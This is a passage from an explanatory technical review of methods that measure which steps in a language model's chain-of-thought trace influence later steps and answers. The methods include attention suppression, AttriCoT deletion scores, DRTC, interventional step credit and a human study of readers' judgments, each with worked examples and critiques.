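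1. Run the model over the finished trace and record the probabilities it gives to every possible next token at each position.
2. Block all later attention to one sentence and run the model over the same text again.
3. At each later token, compute the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Take the logarithm of each divergence and average these logarithms within each later sentence.
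5. Repeat for every sentence in the trace, filling in a matrix with one value for each pair.

A trace of 144 sentences has about 10,300 sentence pairs. Because the model can process a finished text in one pass, computing the whole matrix takes about 145 passes, compared with about 14,500 rollouts for resampling. The matrix also has no sampling error.

The method targets direct effects because the text never changes. In the invented bottles trace, if we block attention to "37 × 48 = 1,776", the model should become much worse at predicting the 1,776 at the start of the next line. But it should still predict the 1,776 at the end of the check, because the line in between also contains that number.

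A "direct" effect here is one that occurs without changing the wording of the steps in between. It can still pass through the model's internal representation of those steps. For example, a sentence may change how the model interprets "that" in the next line, which may then affect its later predictions.

Averaging logarithms favours sentences where many predictions shift slightly over sentences where one crucial number depends on the earlier step. For example, a four-token sentence might contain one number that depends heavily on the blocked step, with a divergence of 2, and three other tokens with divergences of 0.001. The ordinary average is 0.50, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.007. A sentence whose four tokens each have a divergence of 0.01 would score higher, at 0.01.

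### A text with a gap in it

The main objection to attention suppression is that it puts the model in a situation it doesn't normally encounter. The model wrote the later text while it could attend to the blocked sentence, and that text may make little sense without it. If the blocked sentence computes a sum, for example, the next line may use a result whose source the model can no longer attend to. A large divergence might then reflect a general disruption of the model's predictions rather than the loss of the specific information the later sentence needed.

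Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They compared the method's scores with those from resampling, which doesn't require such unusual input, and found a weak positive correlation.

General confusion should affect many later sentences at once, so a value that stands out from its neighbours in the matrix is more informative than a high value alone. Comparing neighbouring values helps least for the sentence immediately after the gap, where strange-reading text and a real dependence are both most likely.

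The model may also compensate for the blocked sentence, as it seemed to do for altered numbers in Kang and colleagues' addition experiments. If it gets the same information from the question or from a restatement, the measured effect will understate the sentence's role in the original run.

### The hexadecimal problem as a set of links

Bogdan and colleagues used the matrix to analyse the trace in which the model first answers 20 bits and later corrects this to 19. They highlight five links between distant sentences.

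| Earlier sentence | Later sentence |
|---|---|
| 12: decision to check the answer of 20 bits | 43: "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits." |
| 43: "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits." | 65: "So, why is there a difference?" |
| 12: decision to check the answer of 20 bits | 66: "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." |
| 32: calculation ending in 419,430 | 46: "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
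| 32: calculation ending in 419,430 | 59: "That seems correct." |

Bogdan and colleagues read the first three links as a pattern of self-correction. The model proposes an answer and sets out to check it, the check produces a conflicting answer, and the conflict leads the model to look for an explanation. The other two links form a smaller pattern within this one, in which the model calculates a value, expresses doubt about it and confirms it. They call the larger pattern a tentative "circuit" in the chain of thought.

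The sentences that the receiver heads attend to most suggest a similar outline. They divide the trace into setting up the decimal conversion, carrying it out, counting the bits, noticing the conflict, and checking both calculations.

Sentence 13, the plan to convert the number to decimal, is in none of the five links, although it changed the final answer more than any other sentence when Bogdan and colleagues resampled the trace. These findings are compatible because once the model has written out the conversion, it can use the results in later sentences without attending to the plan.

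Some of the links may arise simply because a later sentence repeats an earlier one's wording. Sentence 12 is the only sentence before 66 that mentions a possible leading zero. Blocking it may make the phrase "leading zeros" harder to predict, which would create a link even if the decision to check had no other effect. The phrase also expresses the idea that solves the puzzle, so the link could reflect both copying and reasoning. Copying can't explain the link from 32 to 59 in the same way, because "That seems correct" repeats nothing from the calculation. That link is also surprising because sentence 33 restates the value 419,430, which should have made sentence 32 less necessary.

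Bogdan and colleagues chose these links because they are local maxima, higher than the surrounding entries in the matrix. The 74 sentences they analysed form about 2,700 pairs, and a matrix of random numbers that size would have roughly 300 local maxima. The five links make a coherent story, but a reader looking for one would have many links to choose from.

### Guilty or innocent

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied these methods to legal reasoning in a five-day course project, *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*. They had Claude 4.5 Opus invent 92 criminal cases and asked other models for a verdict of guilty or innocent. Most of their analysis used 18 ambiguous cases, in which a model reached each verdict in at least three of ten attempts.

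JeaniceK and colleagues deleted each sentence instead of blocking attention to it, because deletion was simpler to program, then measured how much R1-Distill-Llama-8B's predictions changed over the rest of the trace. Blocking all later tokens from attending to a sentence in every layer has the same effect as deleting it, except that the later tokens keep their original positions.

Most of the strong effects were between adjacent sentences, but some were between distant ones. One example comes from a trace about a man caught with 47 grams of cocaine, who said it was for his own use. Sentence 3 states that the amount exceeded the 28-gram threshold for presuming that he meant to sell it. Removing this sentence noticeably changed the model's predictions in sentence 19, which also says that the amount was above the threshold.

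But both sentences begin with "The prosecution says" and contain the words "the threshold". JeaniceK and colleagues warn that this link, and several others, may come from induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make the model more likely to repeat what followed it. The later sentence would then depend on the wording of the earlier one but not necessarily on its role in the argument.

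They found a similar problem when they removed facts from the case description. The sentences most affected were those that restated the removed fact. To learn whether the model used a fact in its argument, they would also have had to remove the restatements, which they did not have time to try.

JeaniceK and colleagues also linked strongly dependent sentences into chains, with a penalty on links between neighbouring sentences. The chain for the cocaine case runs from the legal threshold to each side's arguments and then to the model's leaning towards innocence. Many other selections of sentences from the same trace would also read sensibly.

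Their finding that the most influential sentences mainly recalled facts came from a separate resampling experiment with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The legal traces contained many fact-recalling sentences, so these could dominate the list of influential sentences even if the average one mattered no more than the average planning sentence. Forced verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter model give some independent support for the finding. They moved sharply towards guilty after a sentence about the quantity of drugs and the equipment found with them, then back to neutral when the next sentence gave the defendant's innocent explanation for the equipment.

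Observed attention was a poor guide to influence in these cases. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, most sentences that mattered under resampling received less attention than average, because recent sentences received the most whether or not they mattered. The test had only five cases with ten rollouts each, so the measured influence was very noisy.

### Changing the weights instead of the text

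Another approach changes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and leaves the text and the attention weights alone. Li, Bai and colleagues proposed this in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (October 2026) to avoid distortion from the model's own repairs and from restatements in later steps.

To score a step, Li, Bai and colleagues:

1. Cut the trace just before the step and force the model to answer.
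2. Train a copy of the model briefly to make it less likely to write that step at that point. An added penalty discourages changes in its predictions on other traces.
3. Show both versions the trace up to the cut, and compute the average log probability per token that each gives to the answer from the first item.
4. Take the absolute difference as the step's credit.

If the average log probability falls from −0.2 to −0.9, for example, the step's credit is 0.7.

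Neither version is given the step itself. The method assumes that a model about to write a step has already partly worked out that step and what will follow, and that this affects the answer it would give if it answered immediately. Interventional Step Credit therefore measures whether the computation behind a step also supports an immediate answer, not how later text depends on the written step.

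Cutting the bottles trace before the first calculation leaves only the question and the plan. When forced to answer at that point, the model is right only 5% of the time, so the score would usually reflect its confidence in a wrong guess. The written calculation could therefore get a low score even if it were essential to everything after it.

Changing the parameters also has side effects. A model trained not to write "37 × 48 = 1,776" might get worse at multiplication in general. Li, Bai and colleagues tested the altered models on 25 unrelated problems and found similar accuracy whether the unlearned step had high or low credit. So general damage probably does not explain the difference between the two groups, though the test could have missed damage to narrower skills.

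They also found that unlearning high-credit steps changed the model's answers much more often than unlearning low-credit steps, which is close to what the score measures by definition. In a more independent test, they deleted increasing shares of the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct traces by a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy generally stayed higher when they chose the steps by Interventional Step Credit than by an attention score from *ATTNPO* (2026), particularly after they had deleted most of the steps. *ATTNPO* looks for attention heads that focus on essential steps while the model writes its final answer.

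The scores can also be used to train models to reason more briefly. Scoring each step requires its own altered copy of the model, so Li, Bai and colleagues scored 1,000 traces per model and trained a separate predictor on those scores. During training, correct answers earned less reward for low-credit steps. The table compares the results with those of training guided by attention, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems.

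| Training method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% correct, 7,754 tokens | 69.4% correct, 6,557 tokens |
| Guided by attention | 61.8% correct, 3,114 tokens | 73.1% correct, 2,922 tokens |
| Guided by Interventional Step Credit | 62.9% correct, 3,319 tokens | 73.9% correct, 2,491 tokens |

The intervention gave slightly higher accuracy in both models, but shorter answers only in the larger one. Observing attention worked almost as well for this purpose.

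## Deleting a step and scoring the later text

Attention suppression requires access to a model's internals and measures changes in the model's predictions for every possible next token. AttriCoT, a method from Wei and colleagues at IBM Research, uses a simpler test. It deletes a step from a finished trace and measures how much less likely the model is to write the same remaining text. The test needs only the log probabilities the model assigns to a text.

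### How AttriCoT works

1. Divide the prompt, the chain of thought and the final answer into units.
2. Run the model over the whole text and record each output unit's mean log probability per token.
3. Delete one unit, run the model over the remaining text, and record the same values.
4. Put the unit back and repeat with every other unit.
5. For each output unit, fit a linear equation that predicts its log probability from which earlier units are present.

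Call the prompt units x₁ to x_S and the output units y₁ to y_T, and let square brackets equal 1 when a unit is present and 0 when it is deleted. The equation for output unit yₜ is

mean log P(yₜ) = Σₛ αₛₜ[xₛ] + Σᵣ βᵣₜ[yᵣ] + γₜ + uₜ,

where the second sum covers only the output units before yₜ. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, γ is a constant, and u is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. It is a structural equation, meaning that it predicts how yₜ responds when someone intervenes on the earlier units.

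Wei and colleagues allow for a penalty that shrinks small coefficients to zero, but they did not use it in their experiments. Without it, and with only single deletions, the regression reduces to subtraction. Deleting yᵣ changes one bracket from 1 to 0, so the prediction falls by exactly βᵣₜ. There is one run for each coefficient and one intact run for the constant, so the equation fits perfectly:

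βᵣₜ = (mean log probability of yₜ with yᵣ present) − (the same with yᵣ deleted).

Suppose the second calculation in the invented bottles trace has a mean log probability of −0.4 per token, and deleting the first calculation lowers it to −1.9. The first calculation then scores 1.5 for its influence on the second. Because e^1.5 is about 4.5, each token becomes 4.5 times less likely on average, and the typical probability falls from 0.67 to 0.15. If the line has ten tokens, the whole line becomes about three million times less likely.

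Averaging over tokens makes long and short units comparable, but it also dilutes local effects. If deleting a step lowers the log probability of one number in a 20-token paragraph by 6 and changes nothing else, the score is only 0.3. The score is negative when the later text is more likely without the step.

The score ignores shifts in probability between tokens that the model did not write, while KL divergence includes them. Wei and colleagues prefer the score because they want to explain the text a user actually has.

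Each run scores every later unit at once, so a trace and prompt with 100 units need 101 runs rather than one for each of the 4,950 pairs. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of units, but the total computation grows faster, because a trace twice as long needs twice as many runs, each over twice as much text.

### Steps that duplicate each other

The linear equation assumes that the effects of separate deletions add up. In the bottles trace, either the second calculation or the check is enough to reach the final answer, so each scores near zero. The equation therefore wrongly predicts that deleting both would do no harm.

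A variant called AttriCoT-2x adds an equal number of runs in which two randomly chosen units are missing. With 101 units there are 5,050 possible pairs, so it tests only 2% of them and will usually miss any particular pair of duplicates. The equation also has no term for "either one is enough". If a run did remove both the second calculation and the check, fitting the equation to the four relevant runs would give each line half of their joint effect. In the experiments, the extra runs improved the results by about 1% or less.

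### Testing the scores

Wei and colleagues evaluated AttriCoT on traces from four reasoning models, which answered nearly 4,000 questions from five datasets. For each output unit, they deleted the earlier unit with the highest score, then the top two, and so on up to 20% of the earlier units. They plotted the fall in the output unit's log probability and measured the area under the curve. The area is larger when the highest-ranked units are the ones whose removal lowers the log probability most.

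They compared AttriCoT with the KL scores of Bogdan and colleagues, but deleted units instead of suppressing attention to them, so the two methods made the same change to the text and differed in how they scored it. They also asked language models to rank the earlier units by their importance for generating a given unit. The models included the one that wrote the trace, a related model without the same reasoning training, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives the areas for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

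| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Deletion scored by KL divergence | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Best ranking by a prompted model | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT beat KL scoring in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-8B on the ZebraLogic puzzles, where KL scoring led 292.4 to 291.7, a difference well below the standard errors of about 3. The other three models' results on ZebraLogic were also close.

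The KL scores in the table are plain averages over tokens. Averaging the logarithms of the divergences gave worse results for every model on GSM8K. For Qwen3-8B, the area fell from 161.3 to 98.5. This supports the concern that averaging logarithms hides large effects on single tokens. Wei and colleagues also found that Bogdan and colleagues' paper describes the logarithmic version but their code does not use it.

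The test favours AttriCoT because both delete units and measure log probability. After one deletion, no other ranking can do better, since AttriCoT's top unit is by definition the one whose removal lowers the log probability most. The later points on the curve are more informative because they involve deleting many units together, and scores from single deletions could have predicted those effects badly if the traces contained many duplicates. AttriCoT's lead suggests that its scores carry over fairly well to joint deletions of the same text.

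The prompted models were at a further disadvantage because their prompts did not define "important" as lowering a log probability. Adding a worked example raised GPT-OSS-120B's area on the Llama traces from 96.2 to 135.8. The example came from AttriCoT's own output, so it may have taught the model what "important" means in AttriCoT. It may also simply have shown how long the list should be, since it listed 20% of the earlier units, the full range of the test, while the sample list in the instructions had only three. A low area therefore does not show that a prompted model misunderstood the reasoning in the trace.

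### Influence by distance

AttriCoT's scores drop quickly over the first few steps after a unit and then level off into a long tail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found a similarly sharp drop with attention suppression. The average effect on the next unit was 0.75 nats after supervised fine-tuning and 1.42 nats after full post-training.

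Some of this short-range influence may only reflect how sentences connect. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) criticizes methods that score a step by how predictable the text is. Such methods overrate phrases like "So, let's calculate step by step", because the text reads less smoothly without them. They also underrate separate checks and intermediate conclusions, which can be removed without disturbing the wording around them. AttriCoT has the same weakness, and the evaluation on deleted text cannot detect it, because a broken transition lowers the log probability in that evaluation too.

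Wei and colleagues also divided the average score of the prompt's units by the average score of all earlier units. This ratio was high at the start of the output, fell, and then rose to a peak roughly 50–80% of the way through. They suggest that the model returns to the question to check its answer. But part of the rise may be an artifact, because a longer trace contains more distant units with very low scores. These lower the overall average and raise the ratio even if the prompt matters no more than before. The pattern was less clear when they compared total scores instead of averages.

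### Directional scores at points of uncertainty

AttriCoT shows whether a step made the later text more or less likely. Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, tries to measure whether a passage pushed the model's predictions in the direction they eventually took. The method also works on a single finished trace:

1. Divide the trace into chunks of 16 tokens.
2. Choose eight positions, called pivots, where the model is unsure of the next token or its predictions change sharply.
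3. Block attention from one pivot to one earlier chunk, leaving every other token's attention alone.
4. Record how the pivot's log probabilities change across the whole vocabulary.
5. Measure how much of that change lies along the direction from the first pivot's log probabilities to the last pivot's.
6. Add up the results over the pivots, giving more weight to the most uncertain pivots and to chunks that support a pivot's top prediction.

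Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. With a chunk visible, the log probabilities at the pivot are −0.2 and −1.7, and with the chunk blocked, both are −0.7. The chunk's effect is the difference, (0.5, −1.0). If the overall direction is (0.6, −0.8), the directional effect is 0.5 × 0.6 + (−1.0) × (−0.8) = 1.1. A positive value means the chunk moved the predictions in the direction the trace took, and a negative value means the opposite.

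It is doubtful that this direction represents progress towards an answer. Next-token predictions depend heavily on local grammar, so the direction may partly reflect that the first pivot comes before a word and the last before a number. In one of Chang's examples, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B misreads the base as 6 while working on the hexadecimal problem. One chunk with this mistake scores −2.1, and Chang interprets it as a brief derailment. But another chunk with the same mistake, "So, in base-6, each digit is 6", scores +1.2.

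Chang applied DRTC to 24 problems with each of four small models and found that influence was concentrated in a minority of chunks. The top 5% of chunks held 23–28% of the total absolute score. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all chunks have equal shares and near 1 when one chunk has almost everything, was 0.50–0.58. Both figures are higher than random scores from a bell curve centred on zero would give (15% and about 0.41), but most of the influence still lies outside the top 5% of chunks.

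Chang ran a larger test on 500 MATH problems, comparing the passages that the method associated with the pivots against random passages of the same length. Blocking the chosen passages had the larger average effect in 355 of the 500 traces, far more than chance would produce. But the random passages could come from anywhere in the trace, and in the smaller experiment, chunks next to a pivot had two to three times the influence of distant ones. If the chosen passages tended to be closer to the pivots, distance alone could explain much of the result.

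The rankings also depend on the number of pivots. The median correlation with the original eight-pivot ranking was 0.34 with four pivots and 0.73 with twelve. No number of pivots is obviously correct, so a user who wants a short list of influential passages could get a quite different list by choosing a different number.

There is some evidence that the top-ranked chunks matter for the answer. Chang partly blurred them by altering the numbers that represent their tokens. This lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 0.34 more than blurring random chunks from similar positions did. The result comes from 19 traces and the best of several settings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 1.19.

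### Approximating deletions with gradients

Gradients can estimate the influence of many steps without a separate run for each. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every token. But the effect of a slight change can be a poor estimate of the effect of deleting a whole step. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradients at several points between a blank input and the real one.

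Wang and colleagues used this method to estimate how much each segment of a trace affected the probability of the correct answer, and found that 30–40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total effect. In the standard form of the method, all the tokens fade in together, so two lines that duplicate each other can share the credit instead of both scoring zero. Wang and colleagues also say that the method captures indirect influence, but because the later words stay fixed, it can only capture influence that passes through the model's internal representation of those words.

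Some gradient methods are slow. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that integrated gradients can take more than ten hours to explain every token of a 5,000-token output. The paper's method treats a span of tokens as a single target and is over 130 times faster than existing methods. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) modifies the backward pass so that the tokens' scores add up exactly to the measured change in log probability. It takes two forward runs and one backward pass, but the paper uses it to explain the influence of words in the prompt, not of reasoning steps.

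Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, combine direct influences into an estimate of total influence. They rescale the influences on each token to sum to one, then multiply them along every path. If an answer gets 0.8 of its influence from a calculation, and the calculation gets 0.5 of its influence from a plan, that path adds 0.4 to the plan's influence on the answer. They set negative influences to zero to keep the totals stable. Because of the rescaling, a token that barely depends on earlier tokens still passes on as much influence as one that depends on them completely.

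### What the model would have written instead

When deleting a step makes the later text unlikely, the model would probably have written something else, but the score does not show what. In the bottles trace, the first calculation scores 1.5, even though the model would almost always redo it if it could continue from the plan. It might also combine the two calculations in one line, "37 × 48 − 589 = 1,187", which would make the original second line unlikely even though the reasoning had hardly changed.

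Deletion can instead understate the influence of plans. In the hexadecimal trace, the plan to convert the number to decimal mattered most under resampling. It would probably get a low deletion score for its influence on most later lines, because the finished text still contains the conversion.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is not enough to support causal claims, because a reasoning model can produce many different traces from one prompt. Chang cautions that resampling after an edit often produces reasoning so different that it is hard to compare with the original. Researchers could score deletions first and then resample only the steps that look important. Resampling ten steps, with 100 rollouts before and after each, would take at most 2,000 rollouts, far fewer than resampling every sentence of a long trace. But this selection would tend to miss plans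 like the one in the hexadecimal trace, so researchers should also resample some low-scoring steps.

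## Can people tell which steps influenced which?

Deleting steps also lets researchers check human readers' judgments of influence. In August 2025, Levy and colleagues asked 80 people to read parts of traces and pick the earlier sentence that had influenced a later one. The participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### The answer key

Levy and colleagues used 15 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B both solved correctly, which gave them 30 traces. A language model split the traces into sentences. To find out which sentences influenced a later one, the target, they:

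1. Delete one earlier sentence and keep everything else before the target.
2. Have the model write the next sentence at temperature 0, the setting at which it always takes the most probable token.
3. Ask a language model to rate how similar the new sentence is in meaning to the target, from 1 to 10.
4. Put the deleted sentence back and repeat with another one.

A rating of 2 or lower meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and 8 or higher meant that it hadn't. They left out the cases in between. They checked 200 ratings by hand and agreed with all of them. Unlike AttriCoT, this method gives a yes or no and shows what the model writes instead.

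The method can't test the influence of the sentence immediately before the target. If the target is sentence 10 and the experimenter deletes sentence 9, the model sees only sentences 1 to 8. It originally wrote sentence 9 from that same text, so at temperature 0 it writes sentence 9 again. Comparing this output with sentence 10 would nearly always show a change. Levy and colleagues therefore excluded these pairs. But other measurements find the strongest influence between neighbouring sentences, and readers might have found those links the easiest to spot.

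### What the participants got right

Each question showed the problem and the trace up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked. One had influenced the target, and the other three were chosen at random from those that had not. As a hint, participants saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion. All participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus. Each answered the same 50 questions, for a total of 4,000 responses.

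Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A person who knew the answer to three of the 50 questions and guessed the rest would average about 29%. But the participants were not simply guessing, because at least half of them chose the same option on 25 of the questions. That option was correct on ten of the 25 (40%). Random choices would do at least that well about 7% of the time. The paper's introduction and results section also give 40% for the majority vote, but its abstract gives 42%, which is not a possible score on 25 questions.

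Participants' backgrounds made no significant difference to their accuracy. Those with a science or engineering background scored 28% and the others 30%. Those with a master's degree scored 29% and those with a bachelor's 28%. People who already knew about reasoning text did no better than people who didn't, though only 12 of the 80 participants were new to it. Frequent users of AI had no advantage either. The median response took 44 seconds, and slower responses were no more accurate.

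The only factor that mattered was which model had written the trace. Participants scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on traces from Qwen3-32B. The overall 29% combines a score well above chance with one below it. People score below chance only if they are drawn towards wrong options. With only about 25 questions per model, a few unusual questions could account for much of the gap. The statistical test allowed for differences between participants but not between questions, so it does not show that the gap would appear on other traces.

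### The sprint question

One question uses the trace about 60-metre sprints. James runs three of them three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total in metres. Its trace begins as follows, with the four options marked:

1. (A) A remark that James is doing sprints.
2. (B) A restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint.
3. The aim, which is to find the weekly total.
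4. (C) "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
5. (D) A remark that the first task is to understand the parts of the problem.
6. A statement that he does three sprints each session, three times a week.

The target is the next sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is C, although B seems the obvious choice because it contains the length. Without C, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find".

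Deleting C made the model stop listing the quantities it knew and start looking for one it didn't. But finding the weekly total requires the 60-metre length, so the model would probably have mentioned that length a sentence or two later. The test covers only one sentence, so it cannot distinguish a fact the model drops from one it postpones.

### Misreading, or a sensitive test?

Levy and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand how models use their reasoning text. The sprint question suggests another explanation, that the answer key includes changes in order and phrasing that no reader would call reasoning. The paper's appendix lists eight questions on which at least half the participants agreed. The majority was right on four and wrong on the four below.

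| Target | Majority's choice | Influential sentence | What the model wrote without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, is that right?" | 60% of $5 is $3 | "Okay, let's see." | "Therefore, the total cost should be..." |
| Asks whether restarting a download loses the progress made | The download has to restart from the beginning | "First, let me break down the problem into parts." | "Let me break it down step by step." |
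| Charleston has 4 times 20 sheep | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | "Seattle has 20 sheep." | A plan to find Charleston's number first |
| "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." | A 100% increase would double the value | Repairs raised the house's value by 150% | "Wait, 150% of the original value..." |

In the download question, the model replaced the deleted sentence with another that means almost the same, and the original target may have come later. This problem led Levy and colleagues to exclude the sentence just before the target, but it evidently affects more distant sentences too. Restating deleted content can also make a question easier. In a question about vacuum cleaner sales, the model restated the sales figures after the experimenters deleted the sentence containing them. The hint therefore repeated much of the correct option, and most participants chose that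 option.

In another question that the majority answered correctly, a small change was enough to count. The target was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After the deletion, the model began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", presumably to reach the same result by multiplication.

The sheep question is better evidence of misreading. The sentence most people chose appears again, almost word for word, just before the target, so deleting the first copy removes no information. A careful reader could have noticed this. The instructions asked what would change if a sentence were missing, so participants who looked for the most relevant fact were answering a different question.

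Levy and colleagues chose the wrong options in a way that penalized that mistake. They deliberately avoided picking misleading options and drew from all the sentences without influence. But in an easy arithmetic problem, the sentences that look most relevant often repeat facts from the question. Deleting them changes nothing because the question still contains those facts, and this overdetermination puts sensible-looking sentences among the wrong options.

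### Why temperature 0 can exaggerate small effects

At temperature 0, a tiny change in probability can change the whole sentence the model writes. Suppose only two sentences can come next, they start with different words, and the model gives the target sentence a probability of 52% and the other 48%. If deleting an earlier sentence reverses those figures, the model writes the other sentence and the test records an influence. If a deletion instead lowers the target's probability from 95% to 55%, the model still writes the target and the test records no influence, even though the effect is ten times as large.

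Close calls like the first are common in reasoning models. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature 0 on different hardware setups, which round numbers slightly differently. In one example, a model assigned probabilities of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have" on one setup, but 46.64% to "know" and 46.65% to "have" on another. With a common 16-bit number format, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's outputs from identical prompts diverged across setups on over 90% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.2% with a more precise 32-bit format.

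Levy and colleagues used the same dedicated hardware throughout to prevent such differences, but some may remain. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the order in which a processor adds numbers also depends on the shape of the calculation, such as how many requests it handles together. Deleting a sentence disturbs the model's probabilities far more than rounding does, so if rounding can reverse a close choice, deleting a sentence like "Okay, let's see" can too.

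A later paper co-written by two of the experiment's three authors, *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), makes a related criticism of studies that change one detail of a prompt and attribute any change in the answer to that detail. On 919 medical cases, changing the patient's gender altered DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence altered it 14.1% of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without the paraphrasing comparison, the model would have seemed especially sensitive to gender.

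Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens, because repeated sampling is not enough. In 14 of 24 comparisons on medical triage questions, the edit had a larger effect than sampling noise, but in 12 of those 14, its effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase. These experiments edited prompts rather than reasoning steps, but the objection applies equally to the answer key, which has no paraphrase baseline.

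### A measurement that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test the two explanations by rebuilding the answer key and grading the same responses again. For each of the 50 questions, they would:

1. Sample the continuation 100 times with the trace intact, and 100 times with each of the four options deleted.
2. Let each continuation run for several sentences, and record whether the target's meaning appears anywhere in it.
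3. Repeat the process with each option paraphrased instead of deleted.
4. Count an option as influential only if deleting it changes how often the target's meaning appears by clearly more than paraphrasing it does.

This would take 25,000 short continuations for the intact and deleted versions and another 20,000 for the paraphrases. Sampling gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no result, and the longer continuation allows for changes in order. The paraphrases test whether the model responds to the sentence's meaning or only to its wording.

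In the sprint question, deleting C might lower the chance that the length comes next from 52% to 47%, but leave the chance that it appears within four sentences at 95%. C would then no longer be in the answer key. If participants did much better on the remaining questions, the original key would explain much of their low score. If they still scored close to 25%, the case that people misread traces would be much stronger. The new key might leave too few questions for a firm conclusion, since some would have no influential option and others more than one. Researchers would then have to write new questions around large effects.

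Even with a better answer key, the test would measure only whether people can predict the next few sentences. It didn't measure whether deleting a sentence changed the final answer, and both models solved all 15 problems. Someone who reads a trace to find out why a model made a mistake needs to recognize which sentences influenced the final answer.

### Reasoning text as stored state

In *State over Tokens* (December 2025), Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues suggest why readers might misjudge which steps influenced which. They argue that the text is the model's stored state, the information a process saves so that it can continue, and not an explanation of what the model did. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while solving a problem on a whiteboard. Between resets, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. The words have to help the person continue,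 but they need not record the thinking or make sense to anyone else.

The comparison fits because a model computes each token from the text so far, and nothing else passes from one token to the next. Models cache some internal results to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the text.

*State over Tokens* uses this picture to challenge two assumptions. The first is that the text shows all the work. A program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, might write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It calculates the sixth number from the first five, as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. But the list doesn't contain that rule, and other rules could produce the same list. The second assumption is that the words mean the same to the model as to the reader. The program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would then write 11,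 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well.

The first point is sound, and the medical diagnosis experiment by Bürger and colleagues is a real example of influences that the text omits. The second point shows only that a private code is possible. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) gives evidence that models often use written numbers at face value. In multi-digit multiplication and similar tasks, replacing a number in the chain of thought changed the later steps and the result to match, except in easy subproblems where the model had learned a shortcut. Numbers like these are stored state, and a reader can also learn something true from them about how the model reached its answer.

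The human experiment does not show that models use a private code either. The influential sentence in the sprint question seems to have had much the effect its English meaning suggests, since a writer who has promised to go step by step is more likely to finish listing the facts. *State over Tokens* itself leaves open whether training on ordinary language pushes models to use words in their ordinary sense.

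The stored-state view also doesn't show which of the two explanations for the participants' low scores is right. It implies that changing the text can change what follows, which is true both of a number the model needs and of a filler phrase that changes the output only because two continuations were almost equally likely. In a shorter web version of the argument, Levy and colleagues describe one safe use of reasoning text. A reader who checks every step and finds the logic valid has good reason to trust the answer, whether or not the model reached it that way.

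## Can language models pick out the important steps from the text?

The two self-checks in Du and colleagues' geometry trace sound similar, but only the second changed the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. Step 220 begins, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup." Step 305 reads, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." The second names a more specific error, but a reader couldn't rely on that to identify the important step, because models also raise specific suspicions that don't affect their answers.

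Levy and colleagues asked people to identify which sentence had affected a later one. Du and colleagues asked language models to predict how much each step changed the final answer, which is closer to what most readers of a trace want to know.

### Two kinds of advantage

If the value V(s) is the chance of a chosen outcome given the prompt and the trace so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the chance once the model has written the next step, a, the step's advantage is

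A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The chosen outcome can be the correct answer or the trace's final answer. Du and colleagues call the advantage towards the final answer self-advantage, and they mostly use this version, because it measures what moved the model towards the answer it gave. The two advantages are identical when the trace ends correctly but can have opposite signs when it ends wrongly. Suppose the model in the bottles problem miscalculates 37 × 48 as 1,766 and finally answers 1,177. Before the mistake, 2% of rollouts end in 1,177 and 95% in the correct 1,187. After it, the shares are 60% and 35%. The mistake therefore has a self-advantage of +0.58 and an advantage of −0.60 towards the correct answer.

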